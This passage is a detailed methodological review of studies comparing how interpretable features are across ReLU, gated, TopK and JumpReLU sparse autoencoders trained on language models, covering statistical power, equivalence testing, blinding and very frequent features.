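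"Similarly interpretable" is a stronger claim than "at least comparable", because it also requires that gated features are not much better. The upper end of the interval is 0.26, or 13% of the scale, and the team never set a margin for deciding whether a difference of that size is negligible. The April abstract had already used "similarly interpretable", and the conference version also made it the conclusion of the rating study, replacing "at least comparable". The data had not changed, so the published conclusion is slightly less well supported than the original.

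The main numbers are the same in the April and conference versions. A caption in the conference version calls the interval from 0 to 0.26 a 95% interval, while the text says 90%. A true 95% interval would be wider and reach slightly below zero. A test for a steady trend in ratings across Gemma's layers has p = 0.37 in the April version and p = 0.037 in the conference version. One of these must be a misprint, probably 0.037, since both versions describe the differences between layers as non-monotone. This misprint doesn't affect the comparison of architectures.

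Even "at least comparable" is less certain at individual sites. In the residual stream the interval extends down to −0.28, so interpretability could be moderately worse there. The overall interval may also be too narrow. If the bootstrap resampled single pairs, as is usual, it treated all 171 as independent. But several raters judged features from the same site and layer, and one unlucky training run could have lowered many ratings at once. An interval that allowed for this would better measure the difference between the architectures, rather than between the particular SAEs trained.

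### Unequal training and unknown sparsity

The team gave the ReLU SAEs dictionaries 50% larger than the gated SAEs' (usually 196,608 features instead of 131,072) to make up for the extra compute that gated training needs. This makes the comparison of reconstruction fair, but its effect on the ratings is unclear. A larger dictionary may split a broad concept into narrower ones, which could be easier or harder to recognise.

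The learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, also differed. The gated SAEs used 0.0003, and the ReLU SAEs for Pythia and Gemma used 0.001 or 0.00075. A reader asked on the forum whether the team had tuned this setting for both architectures. The team had tuned the ReLU value only on a one-layer model. On the larger models, it saw no noticeable effect on the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction and didn't search further. Given the tanh episode, the lack of an effect on that trade-off gives limited reassurance about how readable the features were.

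Sam Marks, a researcher who had worked on SAEs, also pointed out an error on the forum in the derivation of γ, the measure of shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues agreed that they had used the wrong squared distance and corrected it, but they expected the effect to be extremely small because γ is usually close to 1. The correction didn't change the interpretability ratings, which don't depend on γ.

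The most important missing detail is the sparsity of the rated SAEs. The team trained several SAEs at each site with different penalties and reports L0 for these, but doesn't say which ones supplied the rated features. For MLP outputs at layer 13 of Gemma-7B, L0 ranges from 1.4 to 610 in the ReLU SAEs and from 36 to 767 in the gated ones.

The published details don't show whether the team matched the rated SAEs by fidelity or by L0. This affects how to interpret the ratings because the main advantage of gated SAEs is that they reach the same fidelity with about half the L0. If the team matched them by fidelity, the gated SAEs were much sparser. Gao and colleagues later found that simple patterns explain features better in sparser SAEs, so sparsity alone could have produced a difference of 0.13. If the team matched them by L0, the gated SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately and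 their features were, on average, no harder to read, which would be a stronger result for the architecture.

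## TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, June and July 2024

In June 2024, a team at Anthropic scored 100 features from ReLU, gated and TopK SAEs without knowing which SAE each came from. In July, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected 405 blinded ratings of gated, TopK and JumpReLU features, this time from SAEs chosen to have similar L0. Neither team found a clear difference between architectures. Automated measures from the same two months showed some differences, probably at least partly because of weak activations.

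### What OpenAI had measured

OpenAI's paper on TopK SAEs also dates from June 2024, and the two teams described it in conflicting ways. Anthropic wrote that Gao and colleagues had compared measures of interpretability only between different TopK settings, not with ReLU or gated SAEs. A month later, Rajamanoharan and colleagues cited the same paper as a comparison of TopK and gated features that agreed with their own ratings. Neither description is accurate. The paper's main comparisons were these:

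| Measure | SAEs compared |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error at a given L0, and the language model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation | ReLU, gated, TopK and ProLU (a close relative of JumpReLU) |
| How well a single feature identifies a known concept | TopK and ReLU; TopK with different dictionary sizes and K |
| How well simple token patterns explain a feature | TopK and ReLU; TopK with different dictionary sizes and K |
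| Simulation score of a written explanation | Different dictionary sizes and K |
| How narrowly removing a feature affects the output | Different dictionary sizes and K |

Gated SAEs appear only in the first row, so the paper offers no evidence on whether gated or TopK features are easier to understand. It does compare TopK with ReLU on two measures that are relevant to interpretability, which Anthropic overlooked.

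None of the comparisons used blinded human raters. Gao and colleagues inspected features themselves and thought most of those from GPT-2 small were interpretable, even on randomly chosen activations. In GPT-4, they found a large fraction of the random activations were "not yet adequately monosemantic".

The test with token patterns is the more relevant of the two comparisons with ReLU. It uses an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a method that needs little compute and explains a feature as a list of short token sequences. For each text on which the feature is active, N2G finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation. For the earlier "don't stop" feature, that ending might be "don't stop", because "stop" alone leaves the feature inactive. N2G then tests each token by replacing it with padding, and turns the tokens that don't matter into wildcards.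 It also inserts padding at the start to check whether the feature depends on absolute position in the text.

Gao and colleagues built each explanation from up to 16 randomly chosen activations and measured recall on another 16. With equal dictionary sizes and similar L0, TopK had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU and slightly lower precision, at more than 0.9 times the ReLU value. For example, if ReLU explanations had a recall of 0.30 and a precision of 0.60, their F1 score, which combines the two, would be 0.40. With 1.5 times the recall and 0.9 times the precision, TopK explanations would score 0.49.

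The researchers took this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations. A ReLU feature may activate weakly on tokens unrelated to its main pattern. Some of those tokens end up in the random sample of 16, and recall falls because patterns built from other texts don't match them. The test therefore depends on weak activations, where the activation rules differ most.

N2G is a poor substitute for a human rater. It can express only very simple patterns, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, so a feature for an abstract concept would score badly even if any reader could recognise it. The measure also records only whether a feature is active, not how strongly. This makes features active on a large share of tokens trivial to explain, and one of the least sparse SAEs, with 2,048 features and K = 512, scored well for that reason.

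The other comparison with ReLU tested for known concepts using 61 classification datasets, such as whether a person is a journalist or whether a text is in base64 code. For each dataset, Gao and colleagues trained a simple classifier, or probe, on one feature at a time and kept the best result. TopK SAEs generally did better than ReLU SAEs. A good score shows that the SAE has a useful feature for a concept the researchers chose in advance, but it is little evidence about the other features, which make up most of a random sample.

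Gao and colleagues also computed simulation scores for 400 random features from each of many SAEs with different dictionary sizes and values of K. Even with that many features, they found it hard to see trends, though they could use the score to partly detect SAEs that had learned many features that activate very often.

### Anthropic's blind test

At Anthropic, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly compared TopK and gated SAEs with ReLU SAEs. The team had found that the tanh penalty made features harder to interpret, and it wanted to know whether the new architectures did too.

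It first confirmed that gated and TopK SAEs had much lower reconstruction error than ReLU SAEs at a given L0, with little difference between the two. The team had put less effort into optimising them than into its ReLU SAEs, and had not implemented the auxiliary loss that OpenAI used to prevent dead features. In the tanh experiment, a training recipe developed for L1 SAEs may have put the new penalty at a disadvantage. The same bias would have worked against TopK and gated SAEs here, so it can't explain why they did as well as ReLU SAEs in the ratings.

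For the ratings, the team displayed the texts that activated a feature most strongly, along with examples from seven intervals of activation strength. It left out the lowest intervals, which would have given away the architecture. Each feature received two scores from 1 to 5:

| Score | Activation consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear pattern, no exceptions | Varied contexts with an interesting common theme, such as feelings of togetherness |
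| 4 | Clear pattern, one or two exceptions | High-level structure, such as return statements in code |
| 3 | Clear overall pattern, quite a few exceptions | A phrase, category or sentence structure, such as website URLs |
| 2 | Broad theme without structure | One word, including its spellings or translations, such as mentions of "dog" |
| 1 | No pattern | A single token, such as an opening bracket |

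Only the consistency score measures how easy a feature is to interpret. A feature that is active on every opening bracket and nowhere else would score 5 for consistency and 1 for complexity. The complexity score helps identify easily described single-token features, like those in Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model. If an architecture gained consistency by learning simpler features, its complexity score would fall. Jermyn's 2023 rubric added all its items into one total, which could have hidden such a trade-off.

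The team saw "no discernible difference" between the SAEs and expected any difference to be slight. It gave no average scores in the text and did not state how many people scored the features or how many features came from each SAE. The automated test that followed used four SAEs. If the 100 features were split equally among the same number, each SAE had only 25.

A footnote warns that the error bars are probably too narrow, because a few unintelligible features have a large effect on the average consistency. Suppose, for example, that 5% of an SAE's features score 1 and the rest score 5, so the true mean is 4.8. A sample of 25 features will contain none of the low-scoring ones about 28% of the time. Every feature in that sample then scores 5, so an error bar calculated from the spread of the scores has zero width even though the estimate is 0.2 too high. A single low-scoring feature in the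 sample would lower its mean by 0.16.

The footnote is in tension with the claim that any difference will be slight. If the architectures differ mainly in how many unintelligible features they produce, a sample this small provides little evidence about that difference. The result does make a large difference in the typical feature unlikely, at least at the activation strengths the raters saw.

Anthropic also calculated simulation scores for 200 to 250 features from each of four SAEs. A gated SAE and the TopK SAE with K = 20 scored as well as a ReLU SAE that had a lower L0 and a far higher reconstruction error. (A table in the same note lists a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 38, next to a gated one at 37, so the automated test probably used a different, sparser ReLU SAE.)

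If sparser SAEs are easier to explain, as OpenAI's token patterns suggest, the ReLU SAE had an advantage in this comparison and still did no better. The team considered the scores consistent with progress in interpretability, but also suggested that Gated and TopK features may simply be easier to predict because they have far fewer weak activations. A ReLU feature may be slightly active on scattered tokens that its explanation doesn't mention, and a scorer that predicts zero for those tokens is wrong each time. The feature's medium and strong activations could still be as clear as those in a TopK SAE, which would also fit the human ratings.

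The researchers also raised the possibility that a method could fix shrinkage, and so reduce reconstruction error, without changing the underlying directions. Raters would then be judging much the same features, so equal ratings would be expected rather than reassuring. The gated SAE experiments had partly supported this idea, since the best gated dictionary was only slightly better than the best ReLU one when the encoders were removed.

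### Google DeepMind's 405 ratings

The JumpReLU study was larger and better documented. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 9B at three sites (attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream) in layers 9, 20 and 31. For each combination of architecture, site and layer, they picked the three SAEs with L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150, for a total of 81 SAEs.

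Five raters each judged one feature from every SAE, in random order, giving 405 ratings, or 135 per architecture. The procedure closely followed that of Rajamanoharan and colleagues in the gated study, but raters were now asked whether each feature was mostly monosemantic.

This design removes several doubts about the April ratings. All dictionaries had about 131,000 features, whereas the ReLU SAEs in the gated study were larger than the SAEs they were compared with. Every architecture used the same learning rate, batch size and amount of training data (8 billion tokens). Most importantly, the rated SAEs had similar L0, so a difference in sparsity was unlikely to hide a difference between architectures or be mistaken for one. JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than gated ones at equal L0, and at least as well as TopK. Equal ratings would therefore mean that the better reconstruction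 did not noticeably reduce interpretability.

The SAEs were not matched exactly on L0, because the team chose from ones it had already trained. In a separate comparison of activation frequencies, the team mentions that all of the residual-stream SAEs had an L0 below 100. If the rated features came from that set, the residual-stream SAE "closest to 150" was more than 50 below that target. The shared training recipe may also have suited JumpReLU slightly better. The team trained every SAE without momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, after finding in early tests that lower momentum helped JumpReLU a little.

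Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained gated SAEs with two losses, the original and a newer one that weights each activation by the length of its direction. With the original loss, around 40% of the features at layer 20 were dead. The newer loss avoided this and gave a similar trade-off between L0 and reconstruction. The paper's account of the ratings refers only to "Gated" SAEs, without specifying the loss.

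The three architectures had similar distributions of answers. The team plotted the shares of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" with 95% intervals, but reported no significance test. It calculated the interval for each answer separately, treating the other two answers as one category and assuming that the count followed a binomial distribution. With 135 ratings, a share of 60% would have an interval from about 52% to 68%.

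Two shares can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. If 55% of one architecture's features and 68% of another's had earned a "Yes", the intervals would run from 47% to 63% and from 60% to 76%. These overlap, but a direct test of the difference would give p = .03. Requiring intervals not to overlap is too strict because it allows for both estimates being off by their full margins in opposite directions, which is unlikely.

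The binomial method also ignores the fact that the ratings are matched. Each combination of rater, site, layer and sparsity level has exactly one rating for each architecture, which makes 135 matched sets of three. A Friedman test, which ranks the ratings within each set, would have removed differences between strict and generous raters or between easy and difficult layers. It would also have used the order of the answers ("No", "Maybe", "Yes"), which separate intervals for each answer ignore.

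Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the answers only for each architecture as a whole, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. For example, JumpReLU features might be clearer than TopK features at an L0 of 20 and less clear at 150. Differences between sites are a more concrete possibility, since nearly all of the gated advantage in April came from MLP outputs. Each architecture has 45 ratings at each site and 45 at each level of sparsity, which is enough to check roughly for both kinds of difference.

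The study included no ReLU SAEs, so comparing JumpReLU with ReLU requires combining these ratings with the April ones, in which raters answered a looser question about features from different language models. Combining the ratings also compounds their uncertainty. If gated features could be slightly better or worse than ReLU features, and JumpReLU features slightly better or worse than gated ones, the difference between JumpReLU and ReLU could be larger than either of those differences.

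Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the result as consistent with earlier comparisons of TopK and gated SAEs, citing Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI had not compared the two on interpretability, so the only earlier evidence from human ratings was Anthropic's, which covered 100 features across three architectures. The team also mentioned that preliminary experiments on the Pythia models gave very similar interpretability results, but did not publish them.

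### Scores for 154,000 features

The same paper includes a much larger automated study of 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs. The scores came from simulation, with Gemini Flash, a fast Google language model, as both explainer and scorer. It wrote each explanation from sequences that activated the feature to different degrees, along with the activation values. The team needed varied worked examples in both prompts to get consistent results.

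Average scores differed only slightly between architectures, and individual scores varied far more within each one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report a "small but notable improvement" from gated to JumpReLU and a further one from JumpReLU, but their sentence breaks off before naming the next architecture. TopK is the only one left, so the ranking from best to worst is probably TopK, JumpReLU and gated, though the sentence may instead have its words in the wrong order.

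With so many features, sampling error is a minor concern. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, an average over about 51,000 features would have a standard error of about 0.001, and even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. The real uncertainty is larger, because this estimate treats the features as independent and features from the same SAE share a training run. It is harder to decide what a small difference means, because of two details of the procedure.

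The first is that Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanation. It could not see the true activations when predicting, but the explanation could already encode information about them. For example, if a feature with no theme happened to be active on a recipe, a football report and a line of code, the explanation "recipes, football and code" would do well on those texts and fail on new ones. Scoring explanations on new texts would expose this, as in the simulation protocol, which uses separate fragments for explaining and predicting.

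Reusing the texts probably raised the scores of all three architectures. It may also have shrunk the differences between them by raising scores more for architectures with more incoherent features. Tailoring a description to a feature's examples helps more when the feature is incoherent, because a coherent feature's description would also work on new texts.

Each average also combines SAEs with very different sparsity, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out. They used 27 combinations of architecture, site and layer, with five or six levels of sparsity in each. The total of 154 SAEs is not divisible by three, so the three architectures can't all have contributed the same number. A different mix of sparse and less sparse SAEs could by itself produce a gap between architectures. If every architecture scored 0.60 when sparse and 0.50 when less sparse, one with three sparse SAEs and two less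 sparse ones would average 0.56, and one with the opposite mix would average 0.54. The human ratings avoid this problem because they used the same number of SAEs from each architecture at each target L0.

For comparison, the team scored an untrained JumpReLU SAE with random weights. Its features are essentially random directions in the residual stream, with the negative values removed. They scored much lower than trained features, but their average was clearly above zero. The reused texts may explain part of that score. Random directions also respond more to some tokens than to others, so a description of their strongest tokens can have real predictive value.

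The comparison with the random SAE shows that the score can separate trained features from nearly meaningless ones, but not whether it can rank three trained architectures that are close together. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the random SAE came from layer 20, where trained SAEs tended to have their lowest scores. The fairest reference is therefore the trained SAEs at that layer rather than the overall average.

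A month later, Lieberum and colleagues reproduced both sets of results and saw "little discernible difference" between the three architectures in either. This fairly describes the human ratings but omits the small automated improvement that the JumpReLU paper had called notable. Google DeepMind announced better reconstruction "without a hit to interpretability" in *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, and the JumpReLU paper's abstract likewise presents the studies as showing no loss of interpretability. The ratings show only that any loss was too small to detect with 135 answers per architecture, and the team had not set a limit in advance on how large a loss it would accept.

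## How large a difference the human studies could have found

None of the three human studies from 2024 found a clear difference between architectures. That result is informative only if the studies would probably have detected a difference large enough to matter. Their chance of detecting one depended on how many features the raters judged and how much their answers varied between features.

### Statistical power

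A study's *power* is the probability that it gives a statistically significant result when a true difference of a certain size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, and the *detectable difference* is the smallest true difference for which a study has that power.

The calculation starts from the standard error (SE), which measures how much the estimated difference would vary if the team repeated the study with newly drawn features. For n pairs of ratings whose differences have a standard deviation s,

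$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In a one-sided test at the 5% level, an estimate is significant when it exceeds 1.645 standard errors (SE). If the true difference were exactly that large, the estimate would be significant half the time. For it to be significant 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 SE higher, so the detectable difference is about 2.49 SE. A two-sided test has a cutoff of 1.96 SE and a detectable difference of 2.80 SE. Because SE falls with the square root of the number of ratings, halving the detectable difference takes four times as many ratings.

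The power figures below are calculated from the studies' published numbers and do not appear in the studies. Where a study doesn't give a number, the calculation uses a stated assumption. The calculations also treat all ratings as independent, which makes each study look somewhat more powerful than it was.

### Gated against ReLU

Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated from 171 pairs that gated features scored 0.13 higher on the scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. A 90% interval extends about 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the standard error is 0.13/1.645, or 0.079. Multiplying this by √171 gives a standard deviation of about 1.03. The detectable difference is therefore 2.49 × 0.079, or about 0.20, a tenth of the scale.

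The team's own estimate, 0.13, was smaller than that. If it were the true difference, a repeat with 171 new pairs would reach significance about half the time. Raising the chance to 80% would take (2.49 × 1.03/0.13)², or about 390 pairs. A two-sided test, which would be appropriate if the team chose the direction after seeing the data, would need about 500.

This calculation compares means, whereas the team's test compared ranks, but that makes little difference here. An interval that starts at 0 corresponds to a p-value of .05, and the rank test gave .060. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, which matters more because all pairs from the same site and layer come from the same two SAEs. If the particular SAEs the team trained accounted for a tenth of the variance in the differences, the detectable difference would rise to about 0.25.

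Each site had only 57 pairs, so the smallest difference that could be reliably detected at a single site was about 0.34. Low power also exaggerates the results that reach significance. At MLP outputs, an estimate had to exceed about 0.22 to be significant, so if the true advantage there were 0.13, every significant estimate would overstate it by at least 70%. The observed 0.40 may be partly inflated in this way, and a replication would probably find a smaller difference.

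### TopK, JumpReLU and gated

In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the shares of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" answers, with 135 ratings per architecture. They give the shares only in a chart, so assume that about 60% of the answers were "Yes". The standard error of a difference between two shares near p is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 0.06 here. With a two-sided test, the detectable gap is about 17 percentage points. The assumption of 60% is not critical, because any share between 50% and 80% gives a gap of 14 to 17 points.

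Much smaller gaps could matter in practice. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, a 5-percentage-point gap would mean about 6,500 more interpretable features. The study had roughly a 13% chance of detecting that gap, and it would have missed even a 10-point gap more than half the time. Detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power would take about 1,500 ratings per architecture, so each of the five raters would have needed to rate 900 features instead of 81.

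A paired analysis of all three answers, like the one in the gated study, wouldn't have helped much. If the differences varied as much as they did in April, the smallest difference it could have detected was about 0.25 points on the scale from 0 to 2. Within a single site or sparsity level, each architecture had only 45 ratings, so the smallest detectable gap in "Yes" answers was about 29 percentage points.

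### Anthropic's 100 features

Anthropic doesn't say how it divided its 100 features. If they came in equal numbers from four SAEs, each SAE had 25. If consistency scores also had a standard deviation of 1.2 on the scale from 1 to 5, the standard error of a difference between two SAEs would be 0.34. The smallest detectable difference would then be 0.95, nearly the full point that separates "clear pattern, one or two exceptions" from "quite a few exceptions".

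The study was even less able to detect a difference in the number of unintelligible features. If 5% of one SAE's features were unintelligible, about 40% of the other's would have to be unintelligible to give an 80% chance of a significant result with Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts.

| Comparison | Sample | Assumed variation | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated and ReLU | 171 pairs | Standard deviation of 1.03, from the interval | 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 2 (one-sided) |
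| Any two of gated, TopK and JumpReLU | 135 ratings each | 60% "Yes" | 17 percentage points (two-sided) |
| Any two of Anthropic's SAEs | 25 features each | Standard deviation of 1.2 | 0.95 on a scale from 1 to 5 (two-sided) |

All of these are far smaller than the difference Jermyn found between features and neurons in 2023, which was 12 points out of 14. Any of the three studies would almost certainly have detected an architecture whose features were as hard to read as neurons, but could easily have missed one that made 5% of features harder to read.

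### Testing for equivalence

To support a claim that two architectures are similar, a study needs a different test, called an *equivalence test*. Researchers state in advance the largest difference that would not matter to them, known as the margin, and then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. Using a 90% interval is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that gated features are worse by more than the margin and one to rule out that they are better by more than the margin.

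With margins of 0.1 and 0.3, the test would have given these results for the gated study:

| Ratings | 90% interval | Within ±0.1? | Within ±0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 to 0.26 | No | Yes |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.07 to 0.33 | No | No |
| Gemma-7B | −0.04 to 0.29 | No | Yes |
| MLP outputs | 0.18 to 0.63 | No | No |
| Attention outputs | −0.16 to 0.26 | No | Yes |
| Residual stream | −0.28 to 0.12 | No | Yes |

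With a margin of 0.1, the study shows neither that the architectures differ overall nor that they are equivalent. With a margin of 0.3, it shows equivalence overall but not at MLP outputs. But a margin of 0.3 is generous, because it would allow 15 of every 100 features to change from "No" to "Yes", a difference that would matter to someone choosing an architecture for its readable features.

Researchers have to choose the equivalence margin before they see the results, because any interval fits inside some margin. A team that saw the interval from 0 to 0.26 and then chose a margin of 0.3 would learn nothing from the test. Researchers also need the margin to calculate how large the study should be. If gated and ReLU features were exactly equally interpretable, a study would need about 100 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within 0.3, and about 900 pairs for the same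 chance of showing that it is within 0.1.

The other two studies could rule out only large differences. If two architectures in the JumpReLU study had received the same share of "Yes" answers, the 90% interval for the difference between them would still run from −10 to +10 percentage points. Under the assumptions above, the interval for two of Anthropic's SAEs with the same average score would be about ±0.56 points.

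### Weak activations and blinding

More ratings would have helped detect only differences that the raters could see. Anthropic hid the weakest activations from the raters because their patterns would have revealed the architecture. This kept the raters blind to the architecture but also removed the evidence most likely to separate gated and TopK features from ReLU features. Anthropic wrote, however, that it was unclear whether the clarity of weak activations was an important measure.

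The two Google DeepMind studies instead showed examples from the whole range. If Anthropic was right about the patterns, this put their blinding at risk, especially in the gated study. A gated feature's threshold usually leaves a gap between zero and its weakest activations, while a ReLU feature has none. The raters saw a histogram of each feature's activations, and as specialists they could have known what the gap meant. They may not have noticed it or let it affect their ratings, but any bias would probably have favoured the new architecture. The gap was a weaker clue in the JumpReLU study because all three of its architectures cut off weak activations in some way. Asking raters to guess the architecture after each rating would have shown how well the blinding worked.

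Someone who names a feature from its strongest examples can mostly ignore its weak activations. But tracing a computation through every feature active on a token involves many weak activations, and each one that doesn't fit its feature's name could mislead the person doing the tracing.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest a way to separate the effects. They note that the weak activations of a ReLU SAE increase L0 without contributing much to reconstruction, have an "unclear impact on interpretability", and could be pruned after training with little compute. A rating study could include the same ReLU features with and without this pruning. If the pruned versions scored as well as gated features and the originals scored worse, spurious weak activations would explain the difference. If the two versions scored the same, either the weak activations did not confuse the raters or the raters paid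 little attention to them.

Splitting the task between two people would also preserve the blinding. One person writes an explanation from a feature's strong activations. The other reads single texts, some with weak activations and some with none, and decides whether each fits the explanation. The second person sees no activation values, so they have little information for guessing the architecture.

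### Very frequent features

All three studies drew features at random, so they were unlikely to include the few features that are active on a large share of tokens. These features contribute disproportionately to L0, which is the sum of all features' activation frequencies. A feature active on 20% of tokens adds as much to L0 as 200 features that are each active on one token in a thousand. Anthropic also noted that such features have a larger than average effect on the reconstruction.

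The architectures clearly differ in how many they have. In June 2024, Anthropic counted frequent features in four SAEs:

| SAE | L0 | Features active on more than 1% of tokens | Features active on more than 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, K = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| ReLU | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The TopK SAE with K = 50 had 20 times as many features with frequencies above 1% as the ReLU SAE, although its L0 was only about a third higher. The TopK SAE with K = 20 had four times as many as the ReLU SAE, at about half its L0. The gated SAE had more high-frequency features than the ReLU SAE at the lower cutoff but fewer above 1%, although Anthropic wrote that both TopK and gated SAEs had more.

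A month later, Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured activation frequencies on 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens for SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more features active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did, and JumpReLU SAEs had about as many as TopK SAEs, or fewer. The sparsest SAEs had almost none of these features. With a 1% cutoff, gated SAEs instead had about as many frequent features as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at higher L0.

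The researchers found that the very frequent JumpReLU features tended to be less interpretable than others, though less so in sparser SAEs. Their human ratings could not show this. Even in the least sparse SAEs, fewer than 0.06% of features were active on over 10% of tokens, which is at most 78 features out of 131,072. A random sample of 135 features would have about an 8% chance of including even one of them. The finding that the three architectures are similarly interpretable therefore applies to the other 99.94% of features.

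The sample would have included the very frequent features if the researchers had picked a random token and then one of the features active on it, 135 times. In an SAE with 78 very frequent features, those features contribute at least 7.8 to the L0, which was below 100 in all of these SAEs. At least 7.8% of the draws would therefore land on them, giving them ten or more ratings instead of almost none.

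Google DeepMind's earlier manual and automated studies also excluded very rare features. They used a low-frequency cutoff to avoid features with too few examples, according to a footnote in the team's 2025 work on very frequent features.

### An attempt to remove them

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to remove very frequent features from JumpReLU SAEs by changing the sparsity penalty. The standard penalty depends only on L0, so it does not specifically discourage very frequent features that help with reconstruction.

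The new penalty adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency. Leaving out constants, a feature with frequency p costs

$$p + \frac{p^2}{p_0}$$

where p₀ sets the frequency at which the second term takes over. With p₀ = 0.1, for example, a feature active on 0.1% of tokens costs only 1% more than before, while one active on 50% costs 3.0 instead of 0.5.

The team trained SAEs with 131,000 features on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty eliminated most of the very frequent features and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction at a given L0 became slightly worse but still compared favourably with TopK and gated SAEs. The JumpReLU paper had left open whether JumpReLU's advantage over gated SAEs depended on very frequent features, and this result showed that most of it did not, at least on this layer.

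The effect on automated scores depended on how the team averaged them. When they weighted all features equally, there was no clear pattern, though gated and TopK SAEs did slightly better than either kind of JumpReLU SAE. When they weighted features by frequency, the new penalty tended to improve on the standard one, but gated SAEs still seemed to score best at low L0.

A made-up dictionary shows how the two averages can differ. Suppose it has 99,950 features that each score 0.8 and are active on 0.05% of tokens, and 50 features that each score 0.2 and are active on 20%. The equal average is 0.80, but the frequency-weighted average is 0.70 because those 50 features supply a sixth of all activations. The team describes an extreme case in which most features represent pairs of adjacent tokens and a small remainder reconstructs everything else. That SAE would have an excellent equal average even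 though the few features responsible for most of the reconstruction were unreadable.

The team also could not explain why the weighted scores, which fell as L0 rose in most SAEs, began to rise again beyond a certain L0 with the new penalty. They had not tested whether the new penalty made the SAEs more useful, and they worried that it might simply split a very frequent feature into several less frequent ones that were just as hard to interpret. Such a split does lower the penalty, even though L0 stays the same. With p₀ = 0.1, splitting the feature active on 50% of tokens into five active on 10% each lowers the penalty from 3.0 to 1.0.

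### Whether very frequent features have a meaning

Smith and colleagues were not sure that removing such features was the right goal, since the features might represent something nobody had yet learned to interpret. A few months later, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argued in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many of them do. They studied features active on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in JumpReLU SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. Rajamanoharan worked on both projects.

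To test whether training creates these features, the researchers deleted the directions spanned by the very frequent features of a layer 25 SAE from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no very frequent features. When they instead deleted the directions of an equal number of less frequent features, the new SAE learned very frequent features again. Training for longer did not reduce the number of very frequent features.

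This is good evidence that very frequent features depend on something in the activations, but weaker evidence that they mean anything. An SAE may use them simply because some directions vary a lot on almost every token, and leaving those directions out would greatly increase reconstruction error. Deleting those directions from the activations would remove the need for such features whether or not the language model used the directions.

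Many of the very frequent features came in pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions. Feature activations cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions, such as how early or late a token is in its sentence. Together, the two features can be active on most tokens. A rater who judges one feature at a time sees only half of the quantity, which could make the quantity look less coherent than it is.

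Sun and colleagues then looked for the function of individual features. Several of the types they found would be hard to recognise from highlighted text:

- **Position features** track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or context. The highlighted words themselves have nothing in common.
- **Alphabet features** make next tokens that start with a particular letter more or less likely. They accounted for a fifth of the very frequent features at layer 25. A rater would have to look at the predicted tokens to notice the pattern.
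- **Nullspace features** lie in directions with little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing some of them changed how uncertain the model's predictions were. The tokens they promote are mostly meaningless fragments.
- **Meaningful-word features** respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as opposed to function words. Word class predicted many of them fairly well in early layers, with an AUC of about 0.8.

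The type of feature that causes the most trouble for a rating study appears to change its meaning from text to text. One pair of these features seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers pushed the model's activations towards one feature or the other while it continued a text, then asked a language model to judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. They report results for the 11 pairs on which this worked best. The judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

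A rater who sees examples from many documents would correctly say that such a feature is not monosemantic by the usual definition. The feature may still consistently track the current topic. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that it responds to a general property that people find hard to describe.

The researchers explained fewer than half of the very frequent features. They suggest that some of the others may be noisy mixtures of rarer features. A group of very frequent features might also cover the right directions together, even if no single feature matches a concept the model uses. In that case, a low rating for each feature would be accurate, but deleting the group would lose real information. The paper therefore criticises penalties designed to remove very frequent features, citing Smith and colleagues.

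Google DeepMind kept the penalty in a modified form. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for the Gemma 3 models trained with a main penalty that keeps L0 near a target and a secondary penalty on very frequent features. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the secondary penalty prevented such features from forming. A random sample of features from these SAEs would therefore have no very frequent features to miss, but ratings alone could not show whether the information those features would have carried had disappeared or moved to less frequent ones.

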